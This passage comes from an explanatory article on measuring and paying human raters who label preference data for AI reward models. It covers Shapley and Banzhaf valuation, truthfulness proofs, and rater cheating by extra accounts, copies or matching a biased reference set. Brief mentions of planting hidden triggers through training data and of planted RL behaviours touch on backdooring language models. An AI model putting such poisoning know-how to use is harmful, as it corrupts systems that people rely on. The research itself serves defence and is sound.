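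Jia and colleagues reduce the number of runs by scoring random groups and using each result to compare many contributors. Ghorbani and Zou save work by stopping partway through an order once the score is close to the full model's, and giving contributors not yet added zero for that order.

Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources of data, which is close to valuing raters. They trained models to predict cancer from UK Biobank records gathered at 22 health centres, and calculated a Shapley value for each centre. Nottingham's value was clearly negative for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the full dataset, but in Nottingham the patients who developed it were not significantly older than the others. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this difference explains the negative value. If so, a source can get a low value even if its records are accurate, and the same could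 happen to a rater who is assigned unusual questions.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining altogether. It treats each update of the model's parameters as a small game in which the players are the examples used in that update and the payoff is the fall in the reference-set loss. For plain gradient descent, the effect of one small step is roughly the sum of the effects of its examples, so the Shapley value of label $i$ in that step is approximately

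$$\eta\, \nabla F(\theta)^\top g_i(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size applied to each label's gradient. Adding these up over all steps gives the label's value, and the values of all labels add up to the total fall in loss.

With this approximation, a rater's value within a step is the sum of her labels' values, so counting her as one player or many gives the same result. But the result depends on the order in which training happened to use the labels. If training used C's tax labels early and D's late, C may get most of the credit, since the model had less left to learn from D.

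The developer also needs the reference set before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. The original method doesn't carry over directly to Adam and related optimizers such as AdamW. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) aims to address this limitation.

### Noise, and the weight on small or large groups

Let $\Delta_r(k)$ be the average change in score when rater $r$ joins a random group of $k$ colleagues. The Shapley value is the plain average of $\Delta_r(0), \Delta_r(1), \ldots, \Delta_r(n-1)$. If one drops the efficiency axiom, other weights become possible:

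$$\psi_r = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k\, \Delta_r(k), \qquad p_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

These weighted averages are the *semivalues*. Leave-one-out puts all of the weight on $k = n-1$.

One reason to change the weights is that adding data to a large training set usually changes the score very little, and random variation can easily hide the change. *Beta Shapley* (2021) therefore proposes putting more weight on small groups. The weights depend on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

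$$p_k = \binom{n-1}{k} \frac{\mathrm{B}(k+\beta,\; n-1-k+\alpha)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, Beta(16,1) favours small groups and Beta(1,16) favours large ones.

Wang and Jia began by measuring how much random noise in training changes the estimated value of data. They trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and estimated the values of 20 images in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so the rankings were practically unrelated. Five of the images had wrong labels, and their estimated values overlapped heavily with those of the correctly labelled ones. The effect of a rater who has supplied thousands of labels should be easier to distinguish from the noise than the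 effect of a single image.

Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group the same weight. Most of the total weight falls on medium-sized groups because there are far more of them than very small or very large ones. With 40 raters, groups of 14 to 25 colleagues get about 95% of the weight, compared with 30% under the Shapley value. They define a method's *safety margin* as the amount of noise in the scores that it can withstand without reversing the order of two contributors whom the noiseless scores clearly separate. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue.

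The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. A developer trains models on data from random groups of raters, then subtracts the average score of the models without rater $r$ from the average score of those with her. Every run contributes to every rater's estimate. But the values may not add up to the total, so the developer has to rescale them before dividing a bonus pot.

Here are the resulting values for A and B:

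| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Beta(1,16), each rater as one player | +0.71 | −0.29 | +0.41 |
| Shapley, each rater as one player | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| Banzhaf, each rater as one player | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| Beta(16,1), each rater as one player | +0.04 | −0.96 | −0.91 |
| Shapley, labels valued singly and added up | +0.95 | −1.20 | −0.25 |

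The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when there are two players. Otherwise the choice of weights matters a great deal, especially for A, whose value is 16 times as high under Beta(1,16) as under Beta(16,1).

### A simulation of payments, and the case for groups

In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) simulated the effect of such choices on a larger scale. Data dividends are payments to people whose data has already been used by companies to train AI systems. Vincent and Hecht generated artificial data with five features and two classes, and treated each data point as one person's contribution. They trained logistic regression models and measured each person's value in percentage points of accuracy. In most experiments, they drew five sets of 1,000 points and valued each set in batches of 200.

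With the same data and model, changing the weights from Beta(16,1) to Beta(1,16) lowered the highest value of any data point from 7.34 accuracy points to 0.7. They liken Beta(16,1) to adding a data point to 25 others, while Beta(1,16) is more like adding it to 175. The median and spread of the values also fell, and a larger share of people had negative values.

If every value had shrunk in the same proportion, the tenfold drop would not have changed anyone's share of a fixed pot. The rise in negative values is more worrying, because someone must decide whether people with negative values get nothing or owe money. Vincent and Hecht also ran a case study in which US households received payments averaging $2,000, and found that design choices could greatly change how much the payments varied and how far they favoured richer households.

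Larger batches had much the same effect as putting more weight on large groups. Values from batches of 100 and 200 correlated at 0.85 under Beta(16,1), but correlations between batch sizes were weaker when the weight was on large groups. With 16 classes instead of two, the highest value under Beta(16,1) fell from 7.34 to 2.90, while the values under Beta(1,16) spread out. The size of the test set made little difference.

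Vincent and Hecht conclude that valuing groups of people would be better than valuing individuals. In a further experiment, they divided contributors into equal-sized coalitions and calculated a leave-one-out value for each. With fewer, larger coalitions, each was worth more and fewer had negative values. Valuing coalitions also takes much less computation. If everyone in California joined one of ten coalitions, exact Shapley values would require 1,024 training runs. It also lets contributors decide how to share the money among themselves and what counts as good data, instead of leaving that to whoever picked the weights.

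Vincent and Hecht recognise the obvious objection that each coalition must still divide its payment among its members. The argument still has some force for a labelling project. A developer could value five subject teams exactly with 32 runs and pay the members of each team by the hour. This would not find the weak rater on a strong team, but the usual control questions could.

### Very large numbers of contributors

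Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out what happens to a contributor's Shapley value as the number of contributors $I$ grows. They represent each dataset by the average of its examples' features and assume that the utility is a smooth function $F$ of that average. The value of contributor $i$ is then approximately

$$\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\; c_i\; \frac{H_{I-1}}{I}, \qquad c_i = \big\langle \nabla F(\mu^*),\, \mu_i - \mu^* \big\rangle$$

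where $n_i$ is the number of examples that $i$ supplied, $\bar n$ the average number per contributor, $\mu_i$ the average of $i$'s features, $\mu^*$ the average over the population, and $H_{I-1} = 1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac{1}{I-1}$. Since $H_{I-1}$ grows like $\log I$, the value shrinks like $(\log I)/I$, and the error of the approximation shrinks faster, like $1/I$.

Suppose there are 40 raters, 20 like A and 20 like B, with equal numbers of labels. The formula gives $+0.053$ for each rater like A and $-0.053$ for each rater like B. The exact Shapley values are $+0.048$ and $-0.061$. Leave-one-out gives only $+0.013$ and $-0.013$, because it counts only what a rater adds to the other 39.

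In this theory a rater earns credit for differing from her colleagues in a direction that raises the score, and $c_i$ is zero if her labels are typical of the whole population. Feedback that nearly everyone supplies therefore earns little credit. But $F$ encodes the developer's reference set, so if that set contains popular mistakes, a rater can earn credit by making them more often than her colleagues do. Another large gap in the theory is that the utility depends only on average features, so doubling every dataset would change nothing, whereas real models usually improve with more data of the same kind. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't cover many utilities that come from complex training procedures.

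### Why the highest values can make a poor team

Experiments with single data points suggest that hiring the raters with the highest Shapley values would work unreliably. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example of three contributors, retold here with raters. The reference set is one third medicine, one third law and one third tax. In one project, each rater has labelled a different subject. In another, raters 1 and 2 have each labelled both medicine and law, and rater 3 has labelled tax. A model gets a subject right if at least one rater in its project has labelled that subject.

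Every rater's Shapley value is 1/3 in both projects. In the first project, any two raters cover two thirds of the reference set. In the second, raters 1 and 3 cover all of it, but raters 1 and 2 cover only two thirds. The developer therefore can't tell from the values which pair to keep. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the utility function is unrestricted, no method that uses only the Shapley values can be guaranteed to compare two groups better than a coin toss.

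However, if replacing a bad contributor with a good one never lowers the score, the good contributors are exactly those with the highest Shapley values. Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression by flipping some of the training labels. On clean data, selecting by Shapley value did about as well as choosing at random. When many labels were flipped, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections of the same size. Shapley values therefore seem better suited to removing careless raters than to choosing among competent ones.

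Bai and Zhi calculate the cost of ignoring overlap. Suppose a large pool of raters is divided equally among $r$ subjects, and raters within a subject are interchangeable. All of the Shapley values are then equal, so picking the top $k$ amounts to picking at random, which covers on average about

$$r\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^k\right)$$

subjects. With ten subjects and ten places, that is about 6.5. A developer who checks at each step which subjects are still missing covers all ten. In an experiment of this size with real data, selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 of ten categories and step-by-step selection covered 9.7.

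They suggest picking the highest scorers within each category when the developer knows the relevant categories, and otherwise choosing examples that cover as much of the model's internal representation of the data as possible. Neither method works if the differences that matter don't show up in that representation.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but calculate one for every reference example separately. This needs no extra training, because the developer already knows which examples each model got right. Their method, NASH, then builds up a selection $M$ step by step to maximise

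$$\sum_{v} -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(u_v)\Big)$$

where $u_v$ is 1 if the model gets reference example $v$ right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the returns diminish. Once the selection has plenty of support for the medical examples, more of it adds little, and the next choice goes to whatever helps with tax. NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Shapley selection at every size tested, including in fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, and it also improved selection with Banzhaf values. To apply it to raters, a developer would have to keep a separate value for each rater on each reference example, since averaging a rater's values gives the ordinary Shapley value again.

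## What is proved about paying contributors by their effect

The methods described above take each rater's labels as fixed. Paying raters by their measured effect gives them a reason to change what they submit, and researchers have tried to prove that honest work will still earn the most. In most of their theorems, a report is *truthful* if it states what the contributor observed or believes, so a truthful report can be wrong. Some guarantees don't concern the data. For example, *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction that ranks data providers by their asking price relative to the quality and estimated effect of their data, but its formal definition of truthfulness covers only the costs that providers declare.

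Many of the theorems are also meant for hospitals or companies that collect their own data. A rater instead labels items that the developer assigns, which prevents some kinds of cheating but not others.

### Betting on improvements to a model

One early scheme borrows from prediction markets. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, wanted an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to reach a set accuracy and nothing for a near miss. In their scheme, the organiser publishes a model $w$, and anyone can replace it with a new version $w'$ by placing a bet. At the end the organiser reveals the test data $X$, and each participant's profit is the improvement she made:

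$$\text{profit} = L(w; X) - L(w'; X)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the test data. A participant who makes the model worse loses money, so the organiser takes a deposit with each bet to cover the most the participant could lose.

The participant cannot control $L(w; X)$, so she can raise her expected profit only by lowering the expected loss of her own version. Anyone who knows the distribution of the test data therefore does best by submitting the model with the lowest expected loss on it. The scheme also limits the organiser's spending. Each participant starts from the previous participant's model, so the intermediate losses cancel in the sum of the profits, leaving only the total improvement, $L(w_0; X) - L(w_T; X)$. The organiser can cap the total payment by rescaling the loss, as long as the largest possible improvement is finite.

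Raters submit labels instead of models, but a developer could retrain after each rater's batch and treat the change in the model as that rater's bet. Each rater's profit would then be their marginal contribution in one order of arrival, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. Using one order takes far less computation, but it makes pay depend on who started first. Rater A, who judges by correctness, would earn 0.75 if she started after rater B, who always picks the longer response, and nothing if she started before him.

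The result holds even if the test data is wrong. If the people who labelled the data assumed that pharmacies close on Sundays, a participant who knows about their assumption will earn the most by making the model's output match it.

### Paying for influence

Richardson and colleagues apply a similar idea to people who submit data points. Each contributor either makes an observation, which takes effort, or invents one without effort. The buyer pays each of them in proportion to the leave-one-out influence of their data on a test set, at a rate high enough to cover the effort of observing. In their main theorem, Richardson and colleagues prove for linear regression that if contributors believe the errors in their observations average zero, and all the others are truthful, then each one maximises her expected influence by being truthful too. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning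 nobody gains by being the only one to deviate.

The proof starts from the payment, which is proportional to the test loss without a contributor's data minus the loss with it. She can't affect the first loss, so she wants the second to be as small as possible. She doesn't know the true relationship the model is meant to learn, so her own observation is the only report she can expect to move the model towards it.

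That last step assumes that she knows nothing except her observation. Suppose the model is just the average of everyone's temperature readings. She reads 30°C but had expected 20°C from experience, and she trusts both numbers equally. Her best estimate is therefore 25°C, and she expects the other readings to average 25°C too. Reporting 30°C would pull the average above her best estimate, so she does better to report 25°C. Raters also have plenty of experience to form expectations from. If a rater scoring responses out of ten found one surprisingly good, she would have the same reason to move her score towards what she had expected.

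As in the betting scheme, the payments add up to the total fall in loss if the buyer values each data point as it arrives. Updating the model after every point takes a lot of computation, so Richardson and colleagues process the data in batches. They also derive a correction, because with batches the values no longer add up exactly to the total.

They also show that early data earns more. Suppose the buyer starts with $Q$ made-up data points, which stand in for whatever it knew beforehand, and has since received $x$ truthful ones. The next truthful point then reduces the loss by about

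$$\frac{2Q^2 r}{(Q + x)^3}$$

where $r$ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the starting model and those of a truthful one. With $Q = 100$, a point that arrives after 900 others earns a thousandth of what the first one earned. Richardson and colleagues consider this an advantage because it encourages people to report promptly. But raters start work when the developer hires them, and one who joined in the sixth month would earn far less for the same work.

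### When contributors also supply the test set

Richardson and colleagues then ask what happens if only a fraction $p$ of the $n$ reports are truthful and the rest follow some effortless rule, like B's. Let $r$ now be the mean squared difference between the predictions of a model trained on truthful reports and those of a model trained on effortless ones. If the buyer has an independent test set of truthful data, the approximate influence of one more report is

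$$\text{truthful: } \frac{2r(1-p)^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{effortless: } -\frac{2rp(1-p)}{n}$$

For A and B, $r$ is 1, $p$ is one half and $n$ is 200. The formulas give $+0.0025$ for each of A's labels and $-0.0025$ for each of B's. The totals are $+0.25$ for A and $-0.25$ for B, the same as the influence function gave. An effortless report always has a negative expected value, so people who intend to submit one are better off not taking part.

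The reward for an honest report also shrinks as more contributors report honestly. When 95% of reports are truthful, a truthful report has one hundredth of the influence it has when half are truthful. The buyer would have to pay far more per unit of influence to compensate contributors for the same effort, and would need to know in advance roughly how honest they will be.

Often there is no independent test set, and the buyer has to build one from the contributors' own reports. Truthful reports then earn more than effortless ones only if

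$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R_{22} - R_{11}}{2r}$$

Here $R_{22}$ is the error that remains when a model trained on truthful reports predicts other truthful reports, and $R_{11}$ is the corresponding error for effortless reports. If both kinds of report are equally predictable, a truthful majority is enough. Richardson and colleagues call the scheme robust on this basis, but effortless reports are often more predictable than truthful ones.

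B's labels follow length perfectly, so $R_{11}$ is 0. A's labels are unrelated to length, the model's only input, so $R_{22}$ is 1. With $r = 1$, the condition becomes $p > 1$. Raters like B would therefore earn more than raters like A even if only 1% of the team were like B, because each of B's labels both changes the model and makes the test set easier to predict.

### A hidden reference set and a logarithmic score

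Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, prove a stronger result that also covers Shapley values. Their models are Bayesian: they start with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters, and update it with data by Bayes' rule. The developer keeps a reference set $T^*$ that no contributor has seen, and scores the data $D_S$ from a group $S$ by

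$$U(S) = \log p(T^* \mid D_S) - \log p(T^*)$$

This is the increase in the log-probability that the model gives to the reference set after learning from the group's data.

Write $\bar D_r$ for contributor $r$'s true data and $D_r$ for anything else she might submit. She doesn't know what is in the reference set, but her true data imply a probability for every possible version $T$ of it. Averaged over those possibilities, the cost of submitting $D_r$ instead of $\bar D_r$ is

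$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T \mid \bar D_r)}\big[\log p(T \mid \bar D_r) - \log p(T \mid D_r)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(T \mid \bar D_r)\,\|\, p(T \mid D_r)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if both submissions lead to the same predictions. Lying therefore never helps on average. The same argument works when the developer adds other people's data, provided the contributor believes the others are truthful.

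The result extends to Shapley values and all other semivalues. A semivalue for rater $r$ is a weighted sum of terms $U(S \cup \{r\}) - U(S)$ with no negative weights, where each $S$ is a set of other raters. Her data don't affect $U(S)$, and $U(S \cup \{r\})$ is highest in expectation when she is truthful. Truthful submission therefore maximises the expected value of the whole sum.

The theorem also removes the incentive to shade reports towards prior expectations, but only by assuming that everyone agrees on the model and the prior. Contributors then have no extra knowledge to work into their reports. Each contributor must also submit one dataset under one name.

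Sim and colleagues use Shapley values because paying by a truthful score alone can overpay for redundant data. In one of their examples, a contributor's 250 data points were all copies of another contributor's and scored 0.135 on their own, while a different contributor's 300 new points scored 0.131. The Shapley values were 0.042 and 0.049, which correctly ranked the contributor with new data higher.

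In the experiments, one of three contributors either submitted its data truthfully or tried one of five tricks, such as withholding half of its data, submitting everything three times or mislabelling some examples. Truthful submission earned the highest average Shapley value on every dataset. Duplicating data scored lower because it made the model overconfident. Truthful submission still scored highest when the assumptions were slightly wrong, but when Sim and colleagues added enough noise to the reference set, a contributor could score higher by withholding data or adding noise to its own.

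### Why accuracy is a weaker score

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. A contributor can therefore distort her data, or even plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, without lowering her score, as long as the top answers on the reference set stay the same. Sim and colleagues conclude that an accuracy score may not make submitting truthful data strictly better for her than the alternatives.

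The logarithmic score has a problem of its own when raters have to choose between two responses. Suppose a rater thinks the concise response is better in 70% of a large group of pairs, but can't tell which 70%. Her best guess is always the concise response, and if she always picks it, the model might become 99% confident in concise responses. If she is right about the 70%, the model's expected log score would then be $-1.39$ per pair. If she instead picked the detailed response in a random 30% of pairs, the model would learn the right probability and its expected score would be $-0.61$. Paying her by this score would therefore reward her for sometimes answering at random, even though the model's accuracy would be 70% either way.

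A developer could avoid this by asking raters how confident they are or by building their error rates into the model. The theorem allows the relationship between data and the model's parameters to differ from one contributor to another, but everyone has to agree on what each relationship is.

The theorems here also don't cover the standard reward models that developers use. Sim and colleagues tested Bayesian regressions, Gaussian processes and a neural network with one hidden layer. They leave non-Bayesian models to future work because training by minimising a loss makes the proof harder.

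### Which step fails when the reference set is biased

The proof assumes that the reference set comes from the same underlying parameters as the rater's true data. This is what lets it average over $p(T \mid \bar D_r)$. Suppose the rater knows better, and actually expects the reference set to follow some other distribution $q$. Her expected gain from submitting $D_r$ instead of the truth is then

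$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(T \mid \bar D_r)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(T \mid D_r)\big)$$

If $q$ equals $p(T \mid \bar D_r)$, the first term is zero and the gain can't be positive, as the theorem requires. If the two differ, the gain can be positive, and her best submission is whatever makes the model predict the reference set.

In the pharmacy example, half of the pharmacies open on Sunday, but suppose the people who labelled the reference set marked only 10% as open. A rater who phones every pharmacy and reports the truth trains the model to predict a probability of 50%, which gets an expected log score of $-0.69$ per question. If she marks a random 10% as open without phoning, the model predicts 10% and scores $-0.33$, so she would earn more by guessing.

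The proof still holds for a rater who shares the bias. If she sincerely believes that 10% of pharmacies open, her wrong labels are truthful in the theorem's sense, and she expects the reference set to look just as it does. She earns the higher score by being honest. The theorem does not show that truthful labels are correct, though a developer might infer it.

Sim and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor who distrusts the reference set may not be truthful. They suggest removing outliers from the set, which should catch occasional errors. But if most of the people who labelled the set made the same mistake, the outliers might be the correct labels.

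They also consider a version without a separate reference set. Each contributor sets aside part of its data, and the developer scores each contributor on the parts the others set aside. This resembles peer prediction, which pays people for reports that help predict their peers' reports. Truthful submission was again the best strategy in their experiments. But in some cases a contributor who added mislabelled data lowered the others' rewards, because they were scored partly on that data.

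### Fixed budgets and minimum pay

A developer with a fixed bonus pool might divide it in proportion to the raters' measured values. Each rater's share then depends on a total that her own labels affect, and the truthfulness proof doesn't cover payments calculated this way. Sim and colleagues recommend setting the rate in advance and capping the payments, but anyone who reaches the cap has no reason to do better. In one of their tests, submitting three copies of a dataset earned the same capped reward as submitting it honestly.

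Negative values are a bigger practical problem. The betting scheme takes deposits, and Richardson and colleagues rely on expected losses to deter careless people, but a developer would struggle to charge raters for bad labels. If pay can't fall below zero, raters can profit from guessing. Suppose a guesser's measured value is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Her average payment is zero if she has to cover her losses and $+0.5$ if she doesn't. Sim and colleagues make a similar point about guaranteed payments, which would encourage people with no data to submit random data.

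Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, argue for a minimum payment to every contributor. Under payment by marginal value, people whose data adds almost nothing get nothing, although the buyer had to collect and assess their data to find that out. A minimum payment seems fair to members of a labelling team, who can't know in advance which of their labels will be redundant, but it means the developer needs another way to keep out raters who guess.

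### Extra accounts and copied data

Shapley payments also let a rater earn more by registering more than once. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example that applies equally well to raters. Raters E and F each label half of a task, and the model is worth 1 with both halves and nothing with only one. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. E then opens a second account and divides her labels between the two, so the model needs the labels from all three accounts. Each account gets 1/3, and E's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the same labels.

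The example is also the heart of an impossibility theorem. No payment rule can pay every reported account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by opening more accounts. If a model needs the data of all $n$ contributors, one who splits into $k$ accounts multiplies her pay by

$$\frac{nk}{n + k - 1}$$

In a team of 40, a second account would almost double a rater's pay. The Banzhaf value removes the gain in the two-rater example unless the developer rescales the values to fill a bonus pot, in which case E's two accounts get 2/3 of the pot again.

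Few labelling projects fail completely when one rater is missing, so the gains will usually be smaller. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting still raises a contributor's total on average when contributors draw data from the same source, provided that each addition of data improves the model by less than the one before and that these decreases get smaller. Suppose four interchangeable blocks of labels raise a model's score by 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, in that order. If two raters supply two blocks each, both have a Shapley value of 10. If one of them puts her blocks under separate accounts, her total rises to 10.33, a gain of about 3%. A harmful rater can lose by splitting. For example, B's total would fall from $-0.625$ to about $-0.80$ if he divided his labels between two accounts.

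Lee and colleagues propose valuing a rater's work by adding up the Shapley values of her individual labels. A rater then gains nothing by dividing a fixed set of labels under several names, but she can still gain by submitting copies. If raters C and D give identical tax answers, they share 4 points equally. If C then submits her answers again under another name, the 4 points are split three ways and her total rises from 2 points to 2.67.

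Burnat and Davidson try to prevent this by grouping data before valuing it. Their method links items that look like copies, based on evidence such as matching source records or similar embeddings (numerical representations of content). It replaces each group with a standard representative, values the groups, and divides each group's value among the accounts behind it. If the method correctly identifies all the copies and the division ignores how many accounts someone has, contributors gain nothing from extra accounts.

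A test of grouping similar items used artificial data from eight providers with 60 examples each. One provider duplicated data and spread it over several accounts, which multiplied its Shapley payment by 1.74. Grouping reduced the multiplier to 0.96, so the attack slightly lowered the provider's payment. Grouping did not help when a provider divided its data among three accounts without copying anything, because there were no similar items to link. The multiplier was 1.60 without grouping and 1.61 with it, and it fell to 1 only with perfect knowledge of who owned each account.

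The similarity threshold also needs tuning. At 0.95, the method stopped near-duplicates on images but failed on news text. The guarantee covers only payments, so copies can still distort the final model if the developer trains it on the raw data.

### Sabotage during valuation

Contributors who keep their own data can cheat while the developer is measuring its value. In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without handing over their data, so each has to take part in every retraining run. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the server asks an organisation to leave out some of its data, the organisation can corrupt the rest, so that the missing part seems more valuable than it is. In other runs, it can raise the measured value of its data by secretly using all of it.

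In experiments with three companies, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by up to 210% and, in one setting, its leave-one-out value more than 500-fold. Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley, which values each company using only runs in which every company contributes all of its data or none. Under this method, a company that believes its full dataset gives the best model has no reason to lie. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in the same experiments.

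The defences against sabotage and splitting conflict. Truth-Shapley treats each company as one player, and Lee and colleagues show that this leaves it open to splitting. Their own method needs the model's score on parts of each company's data, and a company can sabotage the runs that produce those scores. A developer that already holds all the labels can carry out every run itself, so it can use Lee and colleagues' method without this risk.

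### What a rater could actually do

The sabotage attack is useless to a rater, because the developer has her labels before the valuation starts. She can't invent prompts or submit the same pair three times from one account either. If the developer lets her skip pairs, she can withhold labels that she expects to lower her score.

Splitting and copying require a second account or an accomplice. Either is hard to get in a small team of contractors whose identities the developer has checked, and easier on an open crowdsourcing platform. A rater with two accounts that receive the same pairs could judge each pair once and enter the answer twice. Burnat and Davidson note that any fixed cost per account limits how many accounts are worth opening, so identity checks and qualification tests help.

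However, their grouping method works poorly for preference labels. Developers often assign the same pair to several raters, and honest raters who agree produce identical records. A similarity check would treat this agreement as copying. When Burnat and Davidson introduced false links at a rate of 40% and divided each group's value equally among its accounts, cheating multiplied the attacker's payment by 2.46, a larger gain than with no defence. Developers are better off looking for shared payment details or devices than for matching labels.

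The easiest way for a rater to cheat is to choose the response that is likely to match the reference set. She can do this alone with one account, and a dishonest choice looks the same as an honest one. Keeping the reference set hidden makes this harder, but Sim and colleagues' theorem covers a single submission, while raters may receive bonuses every month. A rater who starts picking longer responses and sees her bonus rise has learned something about the reference set. The developer could replace the set regularly, but what the rater has learned will probably still apply if the same people label the new one.

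## Experiments with planted errors and simulated raters

Real labelling projects rarely have a complete record of which labels are wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a rater with a low measured value is actually bad. Researchers therefore plant errors in an existing dataset, or simulate raters with known failings, and check whether a valuation method identifies them. Simulated raters, however, don't react to being scored or paid, as real raters might.

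### Finding biased labels in a reward model

In one such experiment, Min and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. To imitate raters who like long answers, they picked 20% of the comparisons and marked the longer response as the winner in each. This reversed only 6.56% of all the labels, because the longer response had usually won already.

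A second experiment simulated raters who reward sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. Min and colleagues then reversed the label wherever the losing response was more sycophantic than the winner by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the labels.

Each experiment used its own reference set of held-out Anthropic-HH comparisons. The length experiment used 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the sycophancy experiment used 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one. The researchers estimated how each training label affected the loss on the reference set and flagged the labels that raised it most.

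The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen unaltered label, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Four simpler methods, based on the reward model's uncertainty or on distance from the reference examples, got between 0.533 and 0.616. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro also did worse than influence functions when asked to judge the pairs directly, though both date from 2024 and current models might do better.

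An AUC of 0.8 is less impressive when errors are rare. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the length errors also flagged 34% of the other labels, so only one in seven of the about 5,500 flagged labels was a planted error. For sycophancy, it was about one in 16.

The design also made the length errors easier to find. Every planted error favoured the longer response and every reference label favoured the shorter one, so flagging every choice of the longer response would have caught all the planted errors. In the held-out data, the longer response won 57% of the time. If the training data was similar, this crude rule would also have flagged about 61% of the unaltered labels, giving an AUC of about 0.70. Influence functions did better, so they must distinguish some bad choices of long responses from good ones, but their margin over this rule is smaller than their margin over the published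 baselines.

### Changing the reference set

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that ordinary influence scores treat the reference set as ground truth. When Min and colleagues used a reference set of held-out comparisons in which people had preferred the longer response, the AUC for length errors fell from 0.80 to 0.202. This is far worse than guessing, because most of the planted errors now scored as helpful. A developer who paid by these scores would have rewarded the raters who were biased toward longer responses.

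This reversal also answers the possible objection that gradient size inflated the main result. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a language model during reinforcement learning and tried to trace it to the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Gradient size could have had a similar effect in Min and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't depend on the reference set, so it can't explain a swing from 0.80 to 0.20.

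A reference set can have the right preferences and still be a poor match. Min and colleagues tried 145 comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, in which the more helpful response was again the shorter one, and the AUC was 0.620. The prompts came from real ChatGPT users and were more varied than those in Anthropic-HH, and a newer model had written the responses. The size of the reference set mattered much less. About 50 comparisons were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, and most developers could easily get that many from experts.

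### Unaltered labels, and an attempt at repair

Min and colleagues also searched the original labels without planting errors. They took the 100 labels with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones, and had four people judge again which response was more helpful and honest. Two of the four had co-written the paper, but none could see the original labels. With the length reference set, the judges disagreed with 47 of the flagged labels and 13 of the random ones. With the sycophancy set, they disagreed with 55 and 33.

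The method clearly found some real mistakes. In one flagged comparison, someone asked who to call when locked out of a car, and the original rater preferred a long reply about an app for getting a jump-start over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. But the judges agreed with 38 of the 100 labels flagged for length and called another 15 a tie, so a developer would do better to send flagged labels to a second rater than to delete them.

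The results of repairing the data are less convincing. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the most harmful influence and retrained the reward model. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the reference set from 49.9% to 64.1%, higher than the 58.5% of a model trained on the original labels. However, they had used the same reference set to choose which labels to reverse, so some improvement was to be expected. On held-out comparisons in which people had preferred the longer response, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Accuracy on the two sets combined rose from 47.1% to 49.3%. Even the model trained on the original labels reached only 49.0%, no better than guessing, so it is hard to conclude much from repairing such a weak model. The sycophancy models were better, and their combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70% after the repair, but on only 321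 comparisons.

### Teaching Bob to label like Alice

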